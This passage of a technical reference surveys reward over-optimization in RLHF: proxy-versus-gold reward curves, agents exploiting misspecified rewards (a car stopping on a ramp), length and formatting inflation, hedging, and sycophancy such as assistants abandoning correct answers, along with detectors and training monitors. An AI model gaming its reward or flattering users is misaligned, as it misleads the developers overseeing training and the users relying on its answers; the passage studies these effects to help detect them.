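Putting this back into the formula gives a peak height of βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. The table uses these values and adds a proxy score that rises by 1 for each unit of d. This straight line is a simplification. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but they report that it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

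| d | KL divergence | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 | 3.0 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | 8.0 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 | 12.2 |

The proxy reward rises steadily before and after quality peaks, so a developer who watches only the training score gets no warning, even when the policy is no better than it was at the start.

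The gold curve is also very flat near its peak, staying within about 5% of its maximum from a KL divergence of 10 to one of 35. In a run without a penalty, the square root of the KL divergence grows roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so if the peak came at update 1,000, the 5% band would stretch from about update 700 to update 1,330. A noisy measure of quality could hardly locate the peak within that band, but little gold reward would be lost if an alarm came a few hundred updates late. The gold reward would not fall back to its starting value until about update 2,700.

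Fitting the curve early in the run to calculate the peak in advance is risky, because the exponential magnifies small errors in the fit. If the fitted β is 0.4 but the true value is 0.36, the peak is at a KL divergence of 35 instead of 20. If the true value is 0.3, the peak is at 106.

In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It stopped the policy at a smaller distance but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. According to the formula, covering the same distance in k equal stages, with the reward model retrained for each, would raise the final gold reward by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up, so it can only hold for a limited number of stages.

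The gold reward is itself a proxy for human judgment. The paper lists the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as n grew. At n = 10 it chose "A sponge". At n = 100 it chose an answer about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a lower gold score, an example of over-optimization. At n = 30,000 it chose an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The study could not measure such errors by the gold model because it defined the gold model's scores as correct.

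Later work has largely confirmed the rise and fall, including for DPO. The 2022 study found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues filled that gap in 2026, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters. With their smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two rules are nearly impossible to tell apart, but growth in direct proportion to the data explained only 57%. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. They trained no policies, so they did not test the d log d curve.

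### Sudden changes between small and large agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (January 2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had already given a reason to doubt that exploitation always arrives as gradually as these smooth curves suggest. They trained agents in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood-sugar control, and in an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and compared each with the true objective. In five cases more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those the drop was abrupt.

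In one simulation, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy road. The true goal is a short average journey, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed by keeping traffic on the main road flowing freely, but the stopped car never merged.

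These jumps appeared between separately trained agents of different sizes, not between steps of one training run. They are a reason not to predict a large model's behaviour from a smaller one's, but only indirect evidence that exploitation can begin suddenly during training. When the researchers varied the number of training steps in the Atari game, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then declined. The agents were also much simpler than language models, and their rewards were hand-written. Gao and colleagues, who used language models, saw smooth changes as they enlarged the reward model. Their two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though two sizes are too few to rule out a jump.

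Pan and colleagues also found that most of their proxy rewards correlated well with the true reward, even in agents that exploited the proxies. Most of these proxies would have passed a check on early behaviour.

Because trends could fail to give warning, they tested whether a detector could pick out the bad agents without seeing the true reward. Each detector compared a suspect agent with a trusted agent of acceptable quality, measuring how much their action probabilities differed in situations the suspect agent encountered. It used either the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetrical relative of KL divergence) or the Hellinger distance, then took the average or the range of the differences over the episode. The table gives the AUROC, for which guessing scores 50%.

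| Environment and flaw in the reward | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45% | 60% | 88% |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task. The percentages are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 agents, and the 81% in the first row is 17 correct orderings out of 21. The epidemic result is plausible because the larger agent differed from the smaller one mainly by imposing restrictions earlier, and an average over 200 simulated days can dilute a difference that matters on only a few of them. The KL divergence from a starting model is also an average distance from a trusted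 policy, so it may have the same weakness. The experiment classified finished agents, so it doesn't show when a detector would have raised an alarm during training.

### When a held-out reward model would raise the alarm

A developer can use a held-out reward model to stop training either when the held-out score begins to fall or when the gap between the training score and the held-out score exceeds a limit. These two rules behave differently if the reward models share some of their errors, as the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4 shows.

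Suppose the held-out model makes a fraction s of the training model's error, so that its score is

gold reward + s × (proxy reward − gold reward)

With the straight-line proxy from the table above, this equals d(α − (1 − s)β log d). This is the same curve as before with a smaller β, so sharing errors moves the peak of the held-out score to a higher KL divergence. The gold reward always peaks at a KL divergence of 20.

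| Share of the error in common | KL divergence when the gap reaches 0.5 | KL divergence when the held-out score peaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 20 |
| 25% | 4.7 | 106 |
| 50% | 6.8 | About 3,000 |
| 75% | 14 | Beyond any real run |
| 90% | 44 | Beyond any real run |

Waiting for the held-out score to fall works only if the models' errors are almost independent. If they share half their error, the held-out score is still rising long after the gold reward has dropped below its starting value. The gap is a much more robust signal. In this example, it reaches the limit of 0.5 before the gold reward peaks unless the models share more than about 80% of their error. However, it can stop training too soon. With independent errors, it does so when the policy has achieved only 79% of the possible improvement. The limit is arbitrary, and a real training score would not follow a straight line, but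 the difference between the two rules does not depend on the exact numbers.

In the runs of Bai and colleagues, a gap rule would have raised an alarm at some point after 150,000 samples, depending on its limit. Published data don't show whether the alarm would have been early or late, because nobody asked people to judge those policies. Nobody measured how much error the two halves shared, either.

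The kind of error probably matters more than the amount of data. "Thoghtwise" looks like a quirk of one reward model, and a second model trained on other comparisons might well have given it a low score. Developers can extend this check to a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning sign. But if labelers prefer longer answers, every reward model trained on their choices is likely to learn that preference.

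## Length growth from 2020 to 2026

Length is the clearest example of a preference many labelers seem to share. It is also the easiest feature of a response to measure, so developers can track it without a special detector. Papers from 2020 onwards reported that RLHF made outputs longer, but Singhal and colleagues note that most dismissed the growth as a by-product of PPO.

In monitoring, how to interpret longer answers depends on their cause. If PPO lengthens answers regardless of the reward, the growth doesn't indicate a flaw in the reward model. But if the reward model favors longer answers, the growth may be an early sign of reward exploitation and will probably continue under any algorithm that optimizes the same score.

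### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues tested this in 2023 on three preference datasets. WebGPT has about 20,000 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by forum upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of machine-written assistant replies, in which the worse reply came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model, then used PPO to train a policy with 7 billion parameters for 150 to 200 steps.

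| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Gain in average reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the gain | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To calculate the non-length reward gain, the researchers sorted the responses by length into 20-token bands. Within each band, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the trained policy's. They averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more responses.

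In an invented example with two length bands, short answers initially earn a reward of 0, long answers earn 1, and 80% of the answers are short. Training raises the reward in each band by 0.1 and reverses the proportions, so that 80% of the answers are long. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Only 0.1 of that gain, or 14%, comes from higher rewards within the bands. The other 86% comes from writing long answers more often.

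The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because a gain can only be measured within a length band if both models wrote responses of that length, and the two sets of WebGPT responses barely overlap. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average length down to 120 tokens. The non-length share rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, which may explain why so much of the gain there came from features other than length.

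A more direct test did away with the learned reward. The researchers gave PPO a reward that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

This is highest at the target length and falls evenly on either side. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI models, then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The table shows the share of comparisons each policy won and the average length of its answers in tokens.

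| Source of the answers | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight samples from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward with no information about content did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. The last row suggests that the judges' preference for long answers explains only part of this. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples produced longer answers than the length-only reward did, but those answers won only about half the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference, because padding an answer with repetition would take the policy far from the starting model, while adding description would not. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's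 win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

Some of the added length was probably useful, but not all of it. Another variant of PPO, which rescaled the rewards during training, kept WebGPT answers to 128 tokens on average. The judges preferred these to ordinary PPO's 230-token answers 49% of the time, which suggests that they saw no overall benefit from the extra hundred or so tokens.

### How a slight preference in the data becomes a strong one

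Other experiments in the same study count against the by-product view. DPO, which doesn't use PPO, also lengthened the answers, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. PPO with a reward model for harmlessness didn't increase length. That reward model tended to score shorter responses higher, which makes sense because refusals are short and usually harmless. The outputs eventually became strange in other ways.

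The preference for length was much stronger in the reward models than in the data. Always picking the longer response would match 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, 59.6% of the Stack labels and 63.1% of the RLCD labels. When the researchers used the reward models to score eight responses to each prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.55 for Stack, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.72 for WebGPT, whose labels had the weakest preference for length.

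The natural remedy is to balance the data. The researchers discarded pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response won as often as it lost. The results varied a great deal:

- **Stack:** The correlation with length fell to −0.09. The policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time.
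- **WebGPT:** The correlation disappeared, but so did most of the reward model's accuracy, which fell from 61.5% to 52.6%.
- **RLCD:** The correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

To find out why, the researchers tracked how the reward model scored the two responses in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the difference between the scores stayed near zero, so the model never became confident about which response was better. The pairs it predicted confidently were mostly ones in which people had preferred the longer response, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. The model seems to learn that longer is better from a small number of easy pairs, and to learn little from the rest. Balancing equalizes how many pairs favor the longer and the shorter response, but not how much the model learns from each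 pair, which is probably why the bias can survive it.

*ODIN* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the bias inside the reward model. ODIN produces two scores for each response from the same internal features, and their sum has to predict people's choices. A further training term pushes the two scores apart:

length loss = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

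Minimising this makes one score correlate with length as strongly as possible and removes the other score's correlation with length. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

The paper also reports a simple way to check any reward model by calculating its accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer response and pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

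| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| People preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The ordinary reward model chose the preferred response in 70% of the test pairs, but always choosing the longer response would have scored 66%. When people preferred the shorter response, the model was right less than half the time. If both kinds of pair counted equally, its accuracy would be 63%, and ODIN's would be 64%. Developers can compare accuracy on the two kinds of pair using only a token count and the test pairs they already have, and doing so would have exposed the length bias before the first policy update.

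Even ODIN, whose quality score had a correlation with length of only −0.03, was wrong more often than right when people preferred the shorter response. This is possibly because its training removed the correlation across batches that mix many prompts, which could still leave a preference for the longer of two answers to the *same* prompt.

The policies trained with ODIN were nonetheless better at a given length. Eight college students compared them with policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty, with responses matched at about 220, 238 and 265 tokens. The students preferred ODIN's policies at all three lengths, by a wider margin for longer responses. The study evaluated only three checkpoints from each run, so it does not show when the ordinary policies began to pad their responses.

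### Growth from one round to the next

Most of these figures compare the beginning of a run with its end, but some training methods work in rounds, which provides a few more data points. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a 70-billion-parameter model judged its own answers. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of five. DPO then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one, and the new model did the same in the next round.

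| Model | Average length | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, supervised only | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| Second | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| Third | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The paper gives no unit for the lengths. They grew by 42% in the first round of DPO and by 64% in the second.

The last column shows how often the model ranked pairs of responses from a fixed test set in the same order as people had. This score improved in every round while the answers more than doubled in length, so such a test would not have caught the growth. The pairs came from Open Assistant, the same collection that ODIN used, in which people mostly preferred the longer response. A growing preference for length could therefore even have raised the score, though nobody checked whether it did.

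There may have been nothing to warn about. In blind comparisons on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred each successive model to the supervised baseline by a wider margin, though they acknowledged that length may have contributed to the improvement. During training, they checked the model by having another AI model, Claude 2, compare each checkpoint with the one 200 steps earlier. This was a poor way to detect the drift, because a judge that favors longer answers would approve every small increase in length.

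Later studies of repeated DPO used length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if its responses were as long as its opponent's. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that without a length penalty, the raw win rate and the average response length both rose quickly over three rounds. By the third round, the responses were about three times as long as GPT-4's, and the length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below the raw win rate.

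Controlling for length can also show when further rounds stop helping. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.8% to 16.9% in the third round, while its raw win rate fell less, from 22.4% to 19.8%. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may be the cause.

Length does not always grow in this kind of training. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) controlled length when selecting training pairs. In the first round, for example, it excluded pairs whose preferred response was longer than 2,500 characters. The average length then stayed between 1,555 and 1,596 over four rounds.

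### A doubling in 400 steps

Length growth has continued with newer models and algorithms. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO against a recent reward model for 400 steps. AI judges scored the models on two sets of chat prompts, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard. GR³ is their own modification of GRPO. The table gives average lengths in tokens in brackets.

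| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard. Length measured during training rose continuously, so this is one of the few cases with direct evidence of gradual growth.

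Under GRPO, Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard score rose by 19 points, while its length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell by 6. The benchmarks also use different prompts, so length may not explain the whole difference. But GR³ matched the Arena-Hard gain with answers only a fifth longer than the original model's, so most of the extra length under GRPO was unnecessary.

GR³ divides each reward by a factor that grows with length:

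new reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length of the group)

The group is the set of responses sampled for the same prompt. A more common approach subtracts a penalty for each token, but this lets a policy earn reward by writing very short, bad responses. Every penalty strength the researchers tried with this approach led to rapid shortening and a lower task reward. Division avoids this because the penalty is proportional to the reward, so a bad answer gains almost nothing by being short.

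For chat, α was 0.00133, so a response twice as long as average loses only about 0.13% of its reward compared with an average one. Such a small penalty probably works because GRPO divides the reward differences within each group by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when several responses have nearly the same reward.

### Reasoning models also write more

A longer response can be better because it contains more work. This is easiest to show with models trained on problems with checkable answers, where the reward comes from comparing the final answer with the correct one, not from a reward model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way, wrote steadily longer responses throughout training.

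*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model. The model's responses started at about 500 tokens and grew during training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, rose from 2% to 37%. It also used more words associated with checking and correcting its work. An alarm on response length would have flagged one of the most successful training runs in the paper.

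The researchers describe length as "a consequence, not a cause" of the improvement. To test this, they tried several ways of encouraging longer responses directly. One added a bonus proportional to length:

reward = length / maximum length + (1 if correct, −1 if wrong)

This lengthened responses more than the other methods did, but accuracy fell. More and more responses reached the maximum length before giving an answer. The only method that did not clearly harm performance rewarded words such as "wait" and "verify", up to a limit of 20 per response.

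Models can also improve without producing longer outputs. When reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, accuracy kept rising while length fluctuated or fell.

In March 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed that part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length came from the formula that GRPO optimizes. GRPO compares each response with the group average to give it a positive or negative advantage, which the original formula divides equally among the response's tokens. If two wrong answers of 500 and 2,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.002 in the shorter answer and −0.0005 in the longer one. The update therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, it encourages short ones more per token.

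The paper's corrected method, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by length. It also omits the division by the group's standard deviation, a step that gives some questions more weight than others.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this bias favours longer responses when the model's accuracy is low and shorter ones when it is high. It concludes that the effect is minor in GRPO, because positive and negative contributions roughly balance within each step, but stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that uses the probability of the whole response. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives some experimental support for the mechanism. A simpler training method with the same bias produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

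It is unclear how much of R1-Zero's own growth was an artefact. The March 2025 paper argues that the bias may have contributed, but doesn't measure by how much. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO and similar corrections as only a partial remedy for excess length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct responses with training on incorrect ones, and found the same performance trends with the corrected formula as with the original. The bias can't account for the improvement in accuracy, because it encourages longer wrong answers rather than correct ones.

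*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division by length in popular open-source PPO code, including the library that Singhal and colleagues used for their older runs. So the early view that PPO itself lengthened answers may have been partly right, though for a reason that few people had noticed. The division is unlikely to be the main cause of length growth in those runs, since PPO with the harmlessness reward did not lengthen the answers and balancing the Stack data shortened them. Li and colleagues' GRPO formula omits this division. If their code does too, the doubling in their chat experiments must have come from the reward model.

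A single training run can change response length in both useful and useless ways. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with plain GRPO. On AIME 2024, its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1% while its responses shrank from 13,213 tokens to 11,079. On MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, its responses grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. An average over both sets would have hidden this padding. The version trained with GR³ reached 94.0% on MATH500 with 1,764 tokens.

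### What simple measurements would have detected

Developers could have made all the following measurements with ordinary tools. The measurements differ in the resources they require and in whether they can distinguish padding from useful content.

| Measurement | What it requires | Can it identify padding? |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at each checkpoint | Logged responses | No |
| Perplexity and KL divergence | Logged probabilities | No |
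| Reward within length bands | Logged responses and rewards | Only if the reward model is otherwise reliable |
| Length-controlled win rate | An AI judge for new responses | Partly, subject to the judge's other biases |
| Accuracy and length on the same problems | Checkable answers | Yes, where correctness is all that matters |
| Human comparison at equal length | New human judgements | Yes |

A test of average length would almost certainly have detected the drift first. In the Qwen3-8B run, length on Arena-Hard grew by 1,172 tokens over 400 steps, or about 3 tokens per step if the growth was even. Each step used eight responses to each of 128 prompts. If the training responses grew at the same rate and had a standard deviation of 800 tokens, the increase in their average length would have passed three standard errors between steps 26 and 72, depending on how similar the responses to each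 prompt were. This range is a reconstruction that uses an assumed standard deviation, not a record of an actual alarm.

The study did not establish when quality peaked, so we can't tell whether such an alarm would have been early or late. Qwen3-4B's length-controlled score was lower at the end than at the start, but it may have risen first. The three runs by Singhal and colleagues get the same verdict, *cannot be told from published data*, because the published averages only compare answers before and after training. In the self-rewarding experiment, an alarm after the first round of DPO would have come while human judges still saw improvement.

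The best evidence on training signals comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), which describes training 7-billion-parameter models with many variants of PPO. In the basic version, the reward rose and the training loss stabilized, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the responses to be correspondingly better. The paper recommends monitoring response length, KL divergence from the starting model, and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a policy's text is according to the policy's own probabilities. All three changed markedly when the reward stopped tracking human evaluations. Policies that had gone wrong produced longer responses with lower perplexity, because they had settled into a few fixed patterns.

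But length and perplexity also changed early in every variant, including the stable ones. The researchers suspect that a bias in the reward model is the cause. An early alarm on either quantity would therefore have gone off in both good and bad runs. KL divergence may distinguish them better, since with a suitable penalty the responses improved while the divergence stayed close to zero.

Monitoring the KL divergence from the starting model can miss length growth. In the runs of Singhal and colleagues, the divergence usually fell during the second half of training, yet the final policies still wrote much longer answers than the starting models. A developer who first checked the divergence late in such a run could have taken the fall as a good sign.

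Reward within length bands is more informative and requires nothing extra. A developer could calculate the non-length share of the reward gain at each checkpoint, using a large sample from the starting model as the reference. A share of 2% or 15% would strongly suggest that the policy was earning its reward by writing more. Very early in a run, the total gain is too small for a reliable ratio, and later the checkpoint's outputs may no longer overlap in length with the starting model's. The measurement also relies on the reward model's own scores, so it would count a more flattering answer of the same length as a real improvement.

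Length-controlled win rates avoid that dependence by using a separate judge, and they were the clearest warning signs in the repeated DPO and Qwen3-4B experiments. However, correcting for length can also remove credit for useful detail. Problems with checkable answers don't need this correction. The developer can track accuracy and length together on a fixed set of these problems, sorted by difficulty, and investigate when length grows without a gain in accuracy. Chen and colleagues also recommend logging the share of responses that finish before the length limit. That share fell in their experiments as length grew, and unfinished responses can't earn credit for a correct answer.

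A developer could use a length alarm to decide when to pay for human judgements. The alarm might go off when responses have grown by 10%, and people would then compare responses of similar length from the current policy and the starting model. If they see no difference, they could compare typical responses from each, without matching their lengths, to judge whether the extra text is worth reading.

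## Formatting, hedging, flattery and word choice, 2022 to 2025

A monitor that tracks only length would miss most other changes in a policy's style. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers documented the spread of bold text and lists, excessive hedging, overconfidence, flattery and a set of overused words. For some of these changes, they also measured the reward model's preferences before training any policy against it, which helps show whether a fixed test could have given a warning.

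### How a few hundred comparisons spread bold text

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced the effect of formatting from the preference data to the policy. They took a dataset of comparisons, deleted the pairs that contained bold text or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a few comparisons in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always preferred. To measure the effect, they built 200 test pairs for each kind of formatting and counted how often the reward model scored the formatted version higher. A reward model with no formatting bias would do so half the time.

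| Formatting comparisons added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row represents at most about 500 comparisons in a dataset of some 70,000. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance could explain the first increase for bold text but not the jump to 88%. These few comparisons probably had such a large effect because nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them.

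Ordinary preference data contain a similar slant. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, 7.6% of the preferred responses contained bold text and 4.5% of the rejected ones did. This could be because better models use more bold text. But the test pairs differed only in formatting, and GPT-4 Turbo still chose the bold version 80% of the time and the plain version 1% of the time, and called the rest ties. Five of the six other preference models in the study chose the bold version at least 77.5% of the time.

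The researchers then trained policies against a reward model that favored both bold text and lists. All the policies began from the same supervised model and used the same 60,000 prompts.

| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | Length-controlled win rate | School math problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one pass | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
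| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |

One-pass DPO trains only on responses the starting model wrote, and hardly any of those contained bold text. PPO and repeated DPO keep sampling from the updated policy, so as bold text becomes more common, training has more of it to reward. After the first of the three rounds, the policy used formatting about as much as it did after the whole one-pass run. This suggests that roughly 4% of its responses contained bold text then, and that most of the growth came in the last two rounds.

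This kind of drift also occurred without the added comparisons. Other developers had trained a policy from the same starting model with repeated DPO and an ordinary reward model, and 41.5% of its responses contained bold text.

Nobody tested these policies for drift, but counting the responses that used bold text would have caught it. On the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval benchmark, the starting model would use bold text in about 3 responses and the policy after one round of training in about 34, too large a difference to be due to chance.

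The verdict on whether that alarm would have been early is *cannot be told from published data*. The length-controlled win rate rose in every round, from 20.7% to 28.3% to 33.1%, so quality seems to have kept improving. But the judge was a version of GPT-4, and the win rate was corrected only for length, not for bold text. Scores on tests with checkable answers changed little over the three rounds, from 30.0% to 30.7% on harder math problems and from 63.4% to 62.8% on a coding test.

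### Too much hedging, then too little

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved and possible outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers suspected that this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility (admitting what one does not know). The reward model could have learned this preference and passed it on to the policy. They gave examples but no counts, so the paper doesn't show how common the hedging was or when it developed.

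Later work found the opposite bias. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people who label preference data tend to mark down texts that express uncertainty. In the same year, Leng and colleagues found that reward models favored responses stating high confidence, regardless of quality, and that RLHF made models overstate their confidence. Anthropic's preference data seems to have a similar bias. Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed 15,000 of its comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that an authoritative, assertive tone was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred.

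Misplaced confidence matters because people act on it. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time.

Whether reinforcement learning makes a model more cautious or more confident depends on what the labelers rewarded, so it is easy to write a test that checks for only one of these changes. A developer who had read about the cannonball example in 2022 might have built pairs of direct and hedged answers to easy questions, and required the reward model to score the direct ones higher. A reward model that penalizes all uncertainty would pass this test. To catch it, the test also needs questions that the language model cannot answer reliably, where the hedged answer should score higher.

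A monitor on the policy's outputs can cover both directions more easily, by counting hedging phrases and raising an alarm if they become much more or much less common than in the starting model's answers. To find out whether the change is harmful, the developer would then compare the accuracy of confident and hedged answers on questions with known answers.

### Flattery over the course of training

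InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma and colleagues measured this in five commercial and open assistants, about a year and a half before a ChatGPT update made the problem widely known. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

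To see whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare the responses in each of the 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted which response people preferred 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

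As with length, even a 6-point effect could become large under optimization. In the two-response example at the start of this reference, with β = 0.05, the best policy would give the agreeable response 99% of the time if raters preferred it 56% of the time. But real responses differ in many ways at once, and the same raters also preferred truthful answers.

The researchers tracked three kinds of sycophancy through the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of an older 52-billion-parameter model. The tendency to give more positive feedback when the user likes a text increased in both runs. The tendency to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem increased for Claude 2 but showed no clear trend for the older model. The tendency to give answers that match the user's stated belief increased for the older model but was not among the increases reported for Claude 2. A developer who monitored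 only one of the last two could have missed the drift in one of the runs.

These measurements come from actual training, so a monitor for biased feedback would have recorded an increase each time. But the study set no alarm threshold and did not establish when the increase began, so the published data are not enough to determine whether an alarm would have come early.

Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it at 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, covering every available stage from the base model to the released one. Giving up an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present at every later checkpoint. A monitor that compares the policy with its supervised starting model can therefore miss this habit, because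 the starting model may already have it. The developer also needs an absolute measure, such as how often the policy abandons a correct answer under pressure.

The choice of comparison matters in another way. Sharma and colleagues also optimized responses against Claude 2's reward model with best-of-n sampling, up to n = 32, which reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy. The same reward model reduced sycophancy further when the researchers began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. A comparison with unoptimized responses alone would have missed this room for improvement.

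A fixed test might have revealed the reward model's weakness. The researchers built one from 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response endorsing the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response still won almost half the time. The 95% figure is hard to interpret because the two responses differed in more than whether they agreed with the user. The brief corrections gave no details, while the researchers had used a related reward model to pick each sycophantic response from 4,096 samples.

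### Wrong answers that became more convincing

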